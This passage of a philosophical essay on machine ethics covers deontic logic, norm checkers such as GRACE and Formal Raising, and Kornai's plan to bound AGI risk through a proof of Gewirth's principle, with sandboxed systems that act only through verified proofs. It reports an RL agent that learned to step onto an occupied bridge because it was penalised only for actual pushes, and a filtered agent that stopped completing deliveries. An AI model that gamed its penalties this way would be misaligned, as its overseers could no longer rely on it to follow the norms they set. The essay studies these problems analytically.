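Conflicting duties cause a more serious problem. Suppose the norm base contains a duty to keep the patient's refusal private and a duty to notify her doctor, and both apply. Notifying the doctor means not keeping the refusal private, so by K the duty to notify implies a duty not to keep it private. D rules out having a duty to do something and a duty not to do it, so the premises contradict each other. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the prover can derive a duty to notify the doctor, a duty not to notify the doctor, and a duty to perform any unrelated action.

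Deleting D does not help much, because the two duties then combine into a duty to do something impossible. An impossible statement implies every other statement, so everything becomes obligatory again. A nurse with the same two duties might feel torn, but she would not conclude that she had to do everything.

Duties that apply only because someone has violated another duty also cause trouble. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations, and the philosopher Roderick Chisholm first pointed out that standard deontic logic handles them badly. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) gives an example involving the European Union's data protection regulation. A company must process personal data lawfully. If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase the data. Under an agreement with its customer, it must keep any data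 it has processed lawfully. In the example, the company has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

Most people would conclude that the company must erase Peter's data, and standard deontic logic gives that answer because the company broke the law. But it also implies, by axiom K, that the company ought to keep the data, because the company ought to have processed the data lawfully and ought to keep lawfully processed data.

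When Benzmüller and colleagues entered these statements into a theorem prover, the model finder found no situation in which they all held, and the prover derived a contradiction within a few milliseconds. It also proved that there was an obligation to kill Mary, whose name was in the file only as a second example of a person.

The usual fix is an operator for conditional obligation, O(q/p), meaning "q is obligatory, given p". The logic ranks situations from better to worse instead of dividing them into ideal and not ideal, and O(q/p) is true if q holds in all the best situations where p holds. In the best situations overall, the company processed the data lawfully and kept it. In the best situations where the company processed the data unlawfully, it erased the data. The duties to keep and to erase the data now hold under different conditions and no longer conflict. Benzmüller and colleagues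 report that their example doesn't cause this problem in system E, a logic of this kind by the philosopher Lennart Åqvist.

### LogiKEy: many logics in one prover

LogiKEy, the framework that Benzmüller and colleagues used for this test, translates each deontic logic into higher-order logic, which can express statements about properties and functions as well as individual things. This avoids the considerable work of writing a new prover for each deontic logic. A deontic formula becomes a property that situations can have. For example, "erasing is obligatory, given unlawful processing" becomes "if a situation involves unlawful processing and is at least as good as all others that do, the company erases the data in it". The translation of system E takes about 30 lines of code. There is also a proof that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic,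 so people can rely on existing higher-order provers to check formulas of system E.

Users of LogiKEy work on three layers, with a logic at the bottom, a regulation or ethical theory above it, and particular cases on top. If a case gives an absurd result, they can change the regulation or the logic and run the case again. Higher-order logic is undecidable, so no procedure settles every question in it, but Benzmüller and colleagues report that this is often not a problem. A larger case study formalises Gewirth's argument for a supreme moral principle.

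The data protection test is tiny, and its designers knew in advance that standard deontic logic has trouble with broken duties. It is still informative about the weak claim, because the same norms and facts gave a sensible answer in one logic and an obligation to kill Mary in another. People who supply the norms therefore also have to supply a suitable logic. Benzmüller and colleagues expect it to remain unsettled for quite some time which deontic logic is best.

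Software can find contradictions, but not a premise that is mistaken yet consistent, such as the one in Dennis and Fisher's smart home.

### Reasons as defaults

Conditional obligation deals with broken duties, but the conflict between privacy and notification requires a way to state which duty takes priority. Defeasible rules can do this because they apply by default but yield to a stronger rule or an exception. The philosopher John Horty treats reasons as rules of this kind. On this view, the patient's refusal is a reason to keep that refusal private, and it remains a reason even if a stronger one overrides it.

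Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, sets out Horty's formal version. A default theory has three parts, ⟨W, D, <⟩, where W contains the facts, D contains the default rules and < ranks the rules by priority. For the home-care assistant, they might be:

W: the patient has refused; the risk of harm is serious; notifying the doctor means not keeping the refusal private

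δ₁: if a patient refuses, keep the refusal private

δ₂: if the risk of harm is serious, notify the doctor

δ₁ < δ₂, meaning that δ₂ has the higher priority

The reasoner looks for a set of rules, S, that it can accept together. Three tests determine which rules are binding given S:

- A rule is triggered if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the rules in S.
- A rule is conflicted if the opposite of its conclusion follows from the facts and the conclusions of the rules in S.
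- A rule is defeated if some triggered rule with higher priority supports the opposite of its conclusion.

A rule is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. Horty calls a set of rules S a proper scenario if S contains exactly the rules that are binding given S.

Suppose S contains only the notification rule, δ₂. Both rules are triggered, because the patient has refused and the risk is serious. The privacy rule, δ₁, is conflicted, because notifying the doctor means not keeping the refusal private, and defeated, because δ₂ outranks it. Only δ₂ is binding, so S is a proper scenario. Now suppose S contains only δ₁. δ₂ still defeats it, so δ₁ is not binding and S is not a proper scenario. The assistant must therefore notify the doctor.

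If the rules were not ranked, each rule alone would form a proper scenario. One option is to count as obligatory only what every proper scenario supports, which gives the assistant a duty to do one thing or the other. Another is to count whatever at least one proper scenario supports, which gives it two duties that it cannot fulfil together. Neither option supports any conclusion about setting fire to the house.

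### The refused tablet as a derivation

One of the facts above is "the risk of harm is serious", and somebody has to decide when that is true. Suppose the people who wrote the norm base defined "serious" as a risk of at least 10% if the assistant simply accepts the refusal. If we multiply all the invented risks in the expected-value calculation by six, accepting the refusal carries a 12% risk, so the notification rule applies and the check yields "notify".

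The expected-value calculation instead ranks reminding her above notifying. Reminding has an expected harm of 4.8 and a penalty of 0.5 for annoyance, for a total of −5.3. Notifying has an expected harm of 1.2 and a penalty of 5 for lost privacy, for a total of −6.2.

If the threshold is 15%, a 12% risk no longer counts as serious. The notification rule does not apply, the privacy rule becomes binding, and the check yields "keep the refusal private", which rules out notifying. Both derivations are valid. In the second case, the norms also do not determine whether to remind the patient, so another rule or another part of the system has to settle that.

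| Risk if the assistant accepts the refusal | Expected-value calculation | Norm check, threshold 10% | Norm check, threshold 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Remind | Keep private | Keep private |
| 12% | Remind | Notify | Keep private |
| 20% | Notify | Notify | Notify |

The two methods are more closely related than the middle row suggests. The calculation switches from reminding to notifying at 7.5 times the original risks, which is where accepting the refusal carries a 15% risk. A 15% threshold therefore gives the same advice about when to notify, provided that the three risks rise and fall together. A 10% threshold would do the same if a disclosure cost 3.5 units instead of 5. (Whether choosing the threshold is itself a moral judgement is a separate question.)

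The calculation and the check no longer agree if the risks do not change together. If the patient needs the tablet within the hour, a later reminder does nothing. At a 12% risk, reminding now scores −12.5 and notifying still scores −6.2, so the calculation favours notifying. The check with a 15% threshold still yields "keep the refusal private", because the rule covers only the risk of accepting the refusal. Someone could add a rule for urgent drugs, but they would have to foresee the need for it.

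### GRACE: a checker around a language model

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose using default rules like these to control almost any kind of AI system. They object that current systems usually combine pursuing goals and observing moral limits in a single trained network, so nobody can inspect or dispute the moral part separately.

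GRACE splits the work among three modules. The moral module applies default rules to the facts and passes on a list of permissible types of action, such as "protect this information". The decision module, which contains the original AI system, picks a concrete action that serves its goals and fits one of those types. The guard checks whether the action fits and blocks it if it doesn't. A moral advisor outside the system, who could be a person or a committee, can object to something the system did and give a reason, which the moral module turns into a new rule.

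Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant. It starts with a rule to protect private information and a higher-ranked rule to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private and he has expressed no wish, so only the privacy rule applies, and the assistant does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds a rule to that effect and ranks it above the privacy rule, the only one that had applied. (The privacy rule did not really require doing nothing, since the assistant could have gone on talking to the patient without telling anyone where he was.)

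The patient then sends the same message with a plea not to intervene. The new reporting rule defeats the privacy rule, but nobody has ranked it against the rule about following wishes. The moral module therefore lists both "report the risk" and "follow the wish" as permissible, and the decision module has to choose. It might estimate how likely the patient is to harm himself and whether an intervention would succeed. If it decides to call for help, the guard can check that the number being called belongs to an emergency service.

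This is a problem for the idea that a checker can replace moral deliberation. When the case becomes difficult, the rules no longer settle it, and a language model weighs a man's safety against his wishes. The advisor could supply the missing ranking afterwards, or the designers could have the system ask a person whenever the rules leave a conflict open. But corrections made one case at a time can leave dangerous gaps. In this example, the assistant had to report the risk after the first correction, but a plea to be left alone was enough to make not reporting it permissible again.

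Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that the guard's task of deciding whether a concrete action counts as an action of a given type is also not trivial when outcomes are uncertain, and that it may raise philosophical questions of its own. They mention prototypes for language models and reinforcement learning but report no test results for GRACE. They plan to measure how reliably a full version follows its norms and how much performance it loses by doing so.

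### A delivery robot that learns which rule comes first

Dargasz built and tested a reinforcement-learning counterpart to GRACE for a master's thesis. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Dargasz's agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge in a small simulated world, where people may be standing on the bridge or fall into the water. It needs one rule against pushing people off the bridge and another for rescuing people from the water.

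The agent starts without either rule. A simple program called the "moral judge", which stands in for a human supervisor, reports when the agent has failed in a duty and why. After 100 episodes of this feedback, the agent had learned both rules and the judge's ranking, which puts rescue first. Separate neural networks learned how to deliver packages, how to reach people in the water, and which steps would push someone off the bridge. A filter uses the third network to block such steps unless the rescue rule takes priority.

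In 1,000 test episodes, the agent delivered its package every time. Someone ended up in the water in 631 episodes, and the agent rescued them in all of those. It also pushed people off the bridge 44 times, which equals the number of episodes in which the two duties conflicted.

For comparison, Dargasz trained an agent without explicit rules. It received a single reward that combined delivery, rescue and a penalty for pushing, with weights chosen so that the moral part would always come first. This agent also delivered every package, carried out the rescue in all 874 episodes in which someone fell in, and pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait for one step, let the person leave the bridge, and still reach the water in time. (Its larger number of rescues partly reflects a quirk of the simulation. It had learned where the person would fall and waited there, while the rule-based agent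 often finished its delivery before anyone fell.)

The rule-based agent treated the two duties as incompatible, although a short wait would have satisfied both. Once the rescue rule defeated the rule against pushing, the agent disregarded the weaker rule and took the fastest route. A program could avoid this by first testing whether any sequence of steps satisfies both duties, and applying the ranking only if none does. This test requires predicting consequences, which is much of what a consequentialist program does, but here the program would use the predictions to apply its rules, not to replace them.

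Dargasz also made the outcomes uncertain and started every episode in the middle of the conflict. A collision now had a 50% chance of pushing the person off the bridge, and the person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step. The agent pushed someone in 456 of 1,000 episodes and completed the rescue in 761. When the chance of drowning was 30%, it pushed someone in 450 episodes and completed the rescue in only 413. Its ranking stayed the same because the rules do not include probabilities. Dargasz defends the ranking by arguing that the judge was assumed not to know these probabilities, but concedes that people may object to it because of the last result.

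Deriving the right duty also did not guarantee the expected behaviour. The judge required the agent to stay off the bridge while someone was on it. The network had received penalties only for actual pushes, so it learned to step onto an occupied bridge as long as nobody fell. In another test, a person permanently blocked one of two bridges. An agent trained without the filter kept trying to cross the blocked bridge once the filter was on, and made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes. After training with the filter on, it took the other bridge and delivered every time. Adding a norm checker to an already trained system may therefore keep it within the rules but prevent it from doing its task.

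### Formal Raising and the classification problem

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, use a simpler scheme, in which each norm is a property that an action either violates or does not. The name refers to "model raising", a proposal to teach language models values from the start of training instead of adding them afterwards. People declare an ethical model

ℰ = {(Pᵢ, πᵢ, hᵢ)}

where Pᵢ is a property such as truthfulness, πᵢ is its priority and hᵢ marks whether it is a strict rule. To compare two actions, the program counts the violations at each priority level, starting from the top. At the first level where the counts differ, the action with fewer violations wins. If the counts are the same at every level, the program reports that the model does not settle the matter, so that a person can decide or add a property.

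In one example, an attacker asks where someone is. A truthful answer endangers a life, violating a norm with priority 100, while a lie violates truthfulness, which has priority 50. The program ranks the lie above the truthful answer but still records that the lie violates truthfulness. It needs no separate exception for attackers. The priority numbers only rank the norms, so one violation of a higher-priority norm outweighs any number of violations of lower-priority norms.

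Strict rules override all the others, so an action that breaks one loses to any alternative that does not. Drechsler and Plump's example is non-discrimination, which they illustrate with a choice between discriminating and causing a minor inconvenience. In their sample model, protection of life is not a strict rule, so the program would also let someone die to avoid an act of discrimination. They present the ordering as an illustration and do not claim it is right, but the example shows how easily a reasonable-looking list of rules can have consequences that the people who wrote it may not want.

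Drechsler and Plump wrote the comparison as a short C program and present five worked examples, but no measured evaluation. The examples show how the scheme is meant to work, and their results follow directly from the priorities. The wider plan is to use the program's verdicts during training, for instance as examples of good and bad actions. A language model might also translate policy documents into candidate properties for experts to approve.

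The program needs no definition of "truth" or "autonomy", because it receives the answers to questions such as "does this action violate autonomy?" as input. Suppose an assistant could either pressure a user with misleading emotional appeals or present the facts and let the user decide. The program ranks the second option higher only if something else has already classified the first as manipulative. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that if that classification is wrong, "a formally correct decision may still be inappropriate". They compare this limitation to checking the design of a computer chip, where a proof covers only the design as modelled.

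The refused tablet example shows how much the result depends on this input. Suppose the risk is again 12%, and an action counts as causing serious harm if it leaves a risk of at least 10%. Accepting the refusal then violates "avoid serious harm" (priority 90), and notifying the doctor violates privacy (priority 40). Reminding the patient leaves a risk of 4.8% and discloses nothing, so it violates neither norm, and the program chooses it. With the same risk and threshold, the default rules required notifying the doctor, because they applied the threshold to the patient's situation rather than to each action.

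If whoever classifies the actions decides that reminding a patient who has already said no violates her autonomy, which has priority 70, then notifying ranks above reminding and the assistant calls the doctor.

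## Attempts to derive morality from premises no agent can deny

A norm checker can only apply norms that people have given it. According to the strong derivability claim, the most basic norms need no such input, because an agent that denied them would contradict itself. Gewirth gives the best-developed argument for this claim in his 1978 book *Reason and Morality*. He defends the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires every agent to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being as well as its own. If Gewirth is right, a machine that acts for purposes and reasons well is committed to this principle whatever its designers want.

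### From having a purpose to respecting other agents

Gewirth takes an agent's own point of view and asks what it must accept simply because it acts. His main steps are:

1. I act for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all, so I must regard them as good too.
4. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means holding that others ought not to interfere with them.
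5. I have this right because I am an agent, so every other agent has it too.

In step 2, "good" describes whatever an agent is trying to do, whether or not it is moral. Suppose the patient refuses her tablet because it makes her drowsy and she wants to finish a letter. She regards finishing the letter as good in this sense, just as a burglar regards his burglary as good. Neither could pursue anything while locked up or too ill to act.

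Gewirth defends step 4 by contradiction. If I deny that others ought to leave me my freedom, I accept that they may take it away, and therefore that I may be left without it. But I have already accepted that I must have it, since I cannot pursue any purpose without it.

He regards step 5 as pure logic, because if being an agent is enough to give me the right, every agent has it. Hooker relies on a similar idea, that if reasons justify an action for one agent, they justify it for anyone to whom they apply.

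### A theorem as a safety limit

In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, the computational linguist András Kornai (2014) proposed using this argument to make advanced AI safe. He starts from the observation that we can know some things about a machine without knowing its goals or how it reasons. For example, no machine will ever square the circle with ruler and compass, because mathematicians have proved it impossible. Kornai wants a moral limit that is equally independent of the machine's goals. It would rule out the worst outcomes without telling the machine what to do in every situation.

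He looks for a proof because he doubts that any physical lock could be reliable enough. He takes natural mass extinctions, roughly one every 100 million years, as the background risk humanity has to live with anyway. He calculates that a machine able to destroy humanity could make at most one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations if it is to be no more dangerous than that. His figure assumes 10⁵⁶ operations a year, the most he thinks physics allows, but the limit he cites, one operation per Planck time, is closer to 10⁵¹ a year, which would make the target about one error in 10⁵⁹. By comparison, physicists know even their best-measured constants to only about 12 digits. This comparison is loose, since the precision of a constant is not the failure rate of a lock, and several independent locks fail together less often than one fails alone.

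Kornai also worries about errors in proofs. He estimates that at least one paper in a million in mathematics and physics contains a serious error that went unnoticed for years, and Gewirth's argument takes 380 pages. His proposal therefore depends on someone turning the argument into a formal proof that a computer can check. He argues that, at least for machines able to follow the argument, a successful proof would refute the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal.

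By 2023 a computer-checked proof existed, and Kornai and colleagues based a research plan on it. They propose systems that combine learned components, which supply drives and hunches, with a theorem prover. These systems would run in a sandbox and could affect the world only by producing verified proofs. Developers would give them four series of tasks, starting with understanding formulas and ending with moral reasoning. Kornai and colleagues expect a "safety dividend" because they think a more rational system would be both more capable and safer. They acknowledge that much of this is still a plan.

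### What the proof assistant checked

They rely on a proof by David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller, whose *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018) formalises Gewirth's argument in Isabelle/HOL, the theorem prover that Singh used for Kant. Benzmüller and colleagues later used this work as a case study for LogiKEy.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used a logic of conditional obligation by José Carmo and Andrew Jones. They added a way to handle the word "I", because Gewirth's first step, "I act for some purpose", is about whoever says it. The philosopher David Kaplan had developed a logic for such sentences, in which a sentence is valid if it is true whenever anyone says it. "I am here now" is valid in this sense, although I could have been somewhere else. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used this kind of validity to represent Gewirth's idea that some judgements are unavoidable for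 any agent.

The formal proof needs several premises that Gewirth did not state:

| Premise | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| If an agent acts on a purpose, that purpose is good for the agent | Gewirth |
| If a purpose is good for an agent, so is having whatever the agent needs for it | Gewirth |
| Every agent needs freedom and well-being for every purpose | Gewirth |
| Every agent could have freedom and well-being, and could lack them | Added |
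| Anyone who is an agent is an agent from every point of view | Added |
| If something is possible, it ought to be so, given that some agent necessarily values it | Added |
| If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible | Added, based on a passage in Gewirth |
| Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when it is not possible | Added |

Under these premises, an agent necessarily values its freedom and well-being, so it ought to have them. It therefore ought to be possible for the agent to have them, which by the last premise means that nobody ought to interfere. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define having a right as exactly this duty of everyone else not to interfere. In April 2019, they added a stronger version, which proves that from every agent's point of view, all agents have the right. This version matters most for safety, since the weaker one shows only that each agent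 must claim the right for itself.

A laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* calls the problems that the work exposed in Gewirth's argument minor, and says its aim is not to defend him. But not all the missing premises look minor. The last one also implies that whenever an agent cannot have well-being, somebody is interfering with it. A patient with an untreatable illness would therefore count as a victim of interference even if nobody had done anything to her.

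### The premise that introduces "ought"

The most important addition is the premise connecting what agents value with what ought to be the case, which we can call the bridge premise. In the notation for conditional obligation from the previous section, it says that for any agent a and any state of affairs φ,

◇φ → O(φ / a necessarily values φ)

where ◇φ means "φ is possible". Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call it the weakest premise they could find that makes the proof work.

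The bridge premise is much stronger than it looks. In Carmo and Jones's logic, φ can be obligatory given a condition only if φ and the condition could be true together. The bridge premise makes every possible φ obligatory given that a necessarily values φ, so for every such φ it must be possible that a necessarily values it. The formal system treats "a necessarily values φ" as true everywhere or nowhere, so if it could be true, it is true. Every agent therefore necessarily values every possible state of affairs. Since the condition always holds, anything that could be the case but does not have to be ought to be the case. The patient ought both to have freedom and well-being and to lack them. She would have the right to them even if she never acted for any purpose, so the conclusion does not depend on the starting point of Gewirth's argument.

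Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used a model finder to confirm that their premises were consistent. This check does not detect the problem because Carmo and Jones's logic allows conflicting obligations.

Restricting the premise to things the agent actually necessarily values is a small change that seems to fix the problem. The right to freedom and well-being still follows, now because the agent acts for purposes, but the obligation to lack them does not. The fault is therefore in the formalisation and not in Gewirth's reasoning, but it shows how a proof can pass every check even when its premises mean something nobody intended.

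An agent can deny even the repaired premise. In a world where nothing is obligatory, people would still act for purposes, value them, and need freedom and well-being to pursue them. All the other premises can be true in this world, because the only one of them about obligation is a conditional about what follows if something is obligatory. Yet nobody there has a right to anything. Someone who thinks the real world is like this does not contradict any of the other premises, so the proof gives them no reason to accept the conclusion.

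The bridge premise also covers what any agent values, not just what the speaker values. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller point out that their step from "I have a right" to "every agent has a right" uses only logic, but an egoist would reject the premise before reaching that step, because she thinks only her own purposes create obligations.

The successful check therefore shows that Gewirth's conclusion follows from a particular list of premises. This helps critics, who no longer have to search 380 pages for the step they disagree with. But the strong derivability claim also requires every premise to be undeniable, which a proof assistant does not check.

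### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

Gewirth's argument faces an old objection at its bridge premise. In the eighteenth century, David Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how the latter follow. He is usually read as claiming that purely factual premises never imply a conclusion about what anyone ought to do.

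In 1960, the logician Arthur Prior showed that logic does not strictly rule out deriving a statement about what ought to happen from factual statements. From "the patient refused", it follows that either the patient refused or the assistant ought to notify the doctor, because an "or" statement is true if either part is true. If this "or" statement counts as a statement about what ought to happen, we have derived one from a fact. If it counts as factual, we can combine it with another factual statement, "the patient did not refuse", and derive that the assistant ought to notify the doctor.

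Philosophers have since proved more careful versions of Hume's claim. Gerhard Schurz showed that in a wide range of deontic logics, provided that the logic has no bridge principle linking facts to obligations, any derivation of an "ought" from purely factual premises is trivial, in the sense that the conclusion still follows when we replace the obligatory act with any other act. Such a derivation cannot guide anyone. For instance, "the patient refused" implies that either she refused or the assistant ought to respect her refusal, but it equally implies that either she refused or the assistant ought to burn her house down.

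Gewirth can reply that he starts from agents' judgements about their own purposes, and that these judgements are already evaluative rather than bare facts. This seems a fair answer to Hume's original complaint, but it leaves open whether valuing something commits an agent to an "ought" that applies to others. Kim and colleagues' test propositions avoid the problem because observation only has to establish facts, and the "ought" comes from the ethical principles.

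A 2026 forum post, not peer reviewed, claims a far longer derivation, with 568 steps from five axioms. The axioms are that something exists, that things are what they are, that something is conscious, that contradictions are never true, and that things act according to their nature. The author calls them undeniable because anyone who denies one supposedly has to assume it. For example, someone has to exist in order to deny that anything exists.

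None of the five axioms mentions value or obligation. The author introduces value by defining it as whatever sustains the agent, with coherence as the standard. Norms such as truthfulness and respect for property are then supposed to follow. But an agent could accept all five axioms and not care whether it survives, and the post itself describes the norms as requirements for agents that seek to persist. The author concedes that nobody has yet translated the steps into constraints that a computer could apply.

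### From "I need this" to "I have a right to it"

Even if an agent's values create some kind of "ought", it might not bind other agents. A chess player must protect her king to achieve anything else in the game, but she does not conclude that her opponent ought to stop attacking it. Her own purpose requires her to keep her king safe, and the rules still allow her opponent to attack it.

Gewirth's defence of step 4 seems to overlook this distinction. He argues that I contradict myself if I say both that I must have freedom and that others may take it away. But if "must" means "must, for my purposes", there is no contradiction. I can need my freedom, fight to keep it, and still think that someone who takes it has broken no rule.

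Gewirth's defenders can point out that a chess player who loses can do something else, whereas an agent who loses all freedom and well-being cannot pursue anything. This makes the agent's need more serious than the player's, but it does not explain why that need should give another agent a reason to hold back. Two castaways who each need the last place in a lifeboat can understand each other's situation perfectly and still fight for it.

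The formal proof cannot settle this, because its logic does not distinguish what an agent ought to do for its own purposes from what it morally ought to do. None of the logic's several obligation operators records whose purpose an obligation serves or who must fulfil it. "I ought to have freedom, given my purposes" and "others ought not to interfere" therefore use the same operator, so the prover could not detect a change in the meaning of "ought" between steps 3 and 4.

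Kornai quotes two critics who reject the conclusion more directly. Kai Nielsen thinks the argument "just has to be wrong", and that the only task is to find out where. E. J. Bond objects that it makes wickedness a kind of intellectual incompetence. Kornai replies that this would be good news, since more competent machines would then restrain less competent ones.

### Seeing a contradiction without being moved by it

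Even if Gewirth's argument is sound and a machine understands it, the machine might not act accordingly. Kornai's comparison with geometry does not hold here, because a machine that tries to square the circle will fail, while one that tries to enslave people may well succeed. Its only logical fault would be inconsistency.

Kornai recognises this problem. He cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who noted that someone willing to be called irrational can reject any argument and keep their beliefs. People often contradict themselves without much discomfort, and Kornai gives the example of someone who eats a slice of cheesecake knowing that they should not. Moral philosophers such as Kierkegaard regarded inner division as terrible, but Kornai accepts that self-deception is common, though still dangerous.

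His main reply is that evolution might favour machines that accept the principle. He calls one deductive system "ahead" of another on some matter if it can prove more from the same premises. He hopes for a theorem that any system ahead of one that proves Gewirth's principle must also prove the principle. Machines that rejected the principle would then be weaker reasoners, and the stronger ones would keep them under control. He has no proof of this and describes his remarks as speculative. The claim also seems unlikely to be true, because a machine that rejects the bridge premise can use all the same mathematics and physics as one that accepts it, and so could predict and plan just as well.

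In their 2023 paper, Kornai and colleagues leave open whether the deductive part of a machine should be able to overrule its learned drives, or the other way round. They call this "Hume's problem", after Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions, and plan to try different designs in the sandbox. Their long-term goal is a system that finds the principle so compelling that it cannot depart from it. But if designers have to build in that response, the machine's good behaviour no longer follows from its rationality alone. The designers would then face much the same problem as alignment researchers, who also have to make a system care about the right things.

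Hooker avoids the problem by defining all truly free actions as ethical, so on his account a machine that behaves unethically is not really acting. This preserves the link between autonomy and ethics but offers no protection, since a machine whose conduct counted as "mere behavior" would hurt people just as badly.

### Which agents, and which rights

A rational and well-motivated machine would also have to recognise people as agents. Kornai points out that people have often denied rights to their enemies by calling them subhuman, and asks what would stop a machine from deciding that humans fall below its own standard of agency. He suggests building in the ability to recognise agents, or trying to prove that any rational agent must have it. In Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's proof, the premise that an agent is an agent from every point of view guarantees recognition. A real machine would have to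 work out which things are agents from its sensory input, which is again the problem of predicate classification. The argument also applies only to agents. Kornai treats a machine that only carries out someone else's goals as an instrument, whose maker is responsible for what it does.

The principle gives little guidance in ordinary cases, either. It does not settle what to do about the refused tablet, where the patient's freedom may conflict with her well-being. The formal proof treats "freedom and well-being" as a single property that an agent either has or lacks, so it cannot express this conflict. Gewirth proposed settling such conflicts by giving priority to whatever is more necessary for action, but this rule is not part of the proof. Someone applying it would still have to judge whether one missed dose threatens the patient's ability to act more than a call to her doctor does.

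Kornai and colleagues seem to accept that the principle will not be enough. They note that many moral disagreements concern which of two principles should take priority, and here they expect only "proofs relative to some preference ordering". The machine would derive its answer from a ranking that people had supplied, which is the weak derivability claim.

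## What mathematics says can be computed or checked

Even if people supply the norms, a running system has to work out what follows from them while the answer is still useful, and a system that weighs outcomes has the same time limit. Writers on machine ethics have drawn large conclusions from theorems about what computers cannot do. Most of these theorems concern the worst case or every possible program at once, so their implications for a particular machine depend on the assumptions they make.

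### Checking a derivation and searching for one

Checking a finished derivation is quick, since it only means matching each step against the approved rules. Finding a derivation is much harder.

Propositional logic joins whole statements with words like "and", "not" and "if". A search in this logic always ends, because a program can try every combination of true and false. There are 2ⁿ combinations for n basic statements, or about a billion for 30. No known method avoids this kind of growth in every case.

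First-order logic adds "all" and "some", so it can express "notify every doctor who is treating the patient". Every conclusion that follows from the premises has a finite derivation, so a program that goes through all possible derivations will eventually find one. If the conclusion does not follow, the program may run forever. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell in every case whether a first-order conclusion follows. This means no program can always calculate in advance a limit on the length of the shortest derivation, because a search could then stop at that limit and settle every case.

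This is a problem for derivability checks that have to find their own derivations. It affects deliberation only where a system deliberates by proving theorems, as Singh's Kantian program does. Restricting the logic avoids the problem. For example, the rules about the refused tablet concern one patient and a few actions, so a program can replace "every doctor" with a list of doctors, and the search will end. However, the restricted logic may not be able to express some norms, such as those covering an unlimited number of people.

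Another solution is to require the system that proposes an action to also supply a proof that the action is permitted, as Kornai and colleagues want their sandboxed machines to do. The checker then only has to verify the proof. But a permitted action stays blocked if the proposing system cannot find a proof.

### When the search finds nothing

If the norm base does not mention second reminders, failing to derive that one is permitted does not show that it is forbidden. That step needs an extra rule, and Bringsjord and colleagues in effect give their robots a strict one, under which whatever is not provably permitted is forbidden. Logic equally allows designers to adopt the rule that whatever is not provably forbidden is permitted, which is how many legal systems treat private citizens.

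Both rules also make verdicts less stable than in ordinary logic, where adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Under the strict rule, for example, adding one norm can turn "forbidden" into "permitted".

The strict rule also requires the system to establish that no derivation exists, which is not always possible in first-order logic. A real system would probably stop searching after a time limit, such as two seconds, and treat a failed search as proof that no derivation exists. A slow computer might then forbid a reminder that a fast one permits, given the same norms and facts. This weakness is specific to derivability checks, and a restricted logic removes it if the time limit is long enough for every search to finish.

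### The cost of weighing outcomes and of following rules

A search that is certain to end may still take too long. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, such as n² or n³. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, by the philosopher Jakob Stenseke, illustrates an intractable problem with a salad bar, where ingredients that taste good separately may taste awful together. To be sure of the best salad from 30 ingredients, a customer must consider 1,073,741,823 combinations, which takes 34 years at one per second. An assistant choosing the best combination of actions has the same problem if the actions affect each other.

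Stenseke reports that Lindner and colleagues (2020) compared how hard it is to decide whether a plan is permissible under different ethical theories. Under two simple deontological tests, the time needed grows in proportion to the size of the input. Under utilitarianism, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Computer scientists expect such problems to take exponential time. A program can check a list of actions for forbidden ones, but to show that a plan has the best outcome, it must also consider what else the agent could have done.

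Predicting outcomes is also hard. In the table, "NP-hard" means at least as hard as a large family of problems whose solutions are quick to check but which nobody knows how to solve quickly.

| Task | Difficulty | What makes it easier |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the exact probability of an event from a network of causes | NP-hard | Causes that form a simple chain |
| Approximate that probability | NP-hard | No probabilities close to zero |
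| Plan for a limited period with partial information | PSPACE-complete | A simpler description of the situation |
| Plan for an unlimited future with partial information | No program can do it in every case | A limited period |
| Divide attention among things that change while nobody is watching | At least as hard as any PSPACE problem, even to approximate | A limit on attention that has to hold only on average |

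Stenseke's example of the last task is a kindergarten with more children than babysitters.

These results count against a consequentialist machine that is meant to find the best outcome in every case. They matter less for one that only has to do well in typical cases. For example, the causes that matter when a patient misses a tablet may form a small, simple network. But a network simple enough for quick calculation may leave out something important. The results also do not refute consequentialism as a theory of what is right. Stenseke notes that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered it as a standard for judging acts, not as a strict procedure for making decisions.

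Rule-following is also harder than the comparison of plans suggests, because the comparison leaves out predicate classification, which means deciding whether a rule's terms apply to a situation. If the situation has already been classified correctly, and the rule gives the right response to every situation of that kind, the machine could look up its response. But a table covering every combination of 30 yes-or-no facts would have about a billion rows. Stenseke points out that people find laws fairly easy to follow partly because courts interpret them, and that legislators often leave the wording vague on purpose.

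Applying a norm about consequences also requires computation to predict them. Before a checker can apply "notify the doctor if the risk of serious harm is at least 10%", something has to estimate the risk. The complexity results therefore count against both approaches, although people can reduce the computation a norm checker needs by writing norms that require little prediction, such as "notify the doctor after two missed doses".

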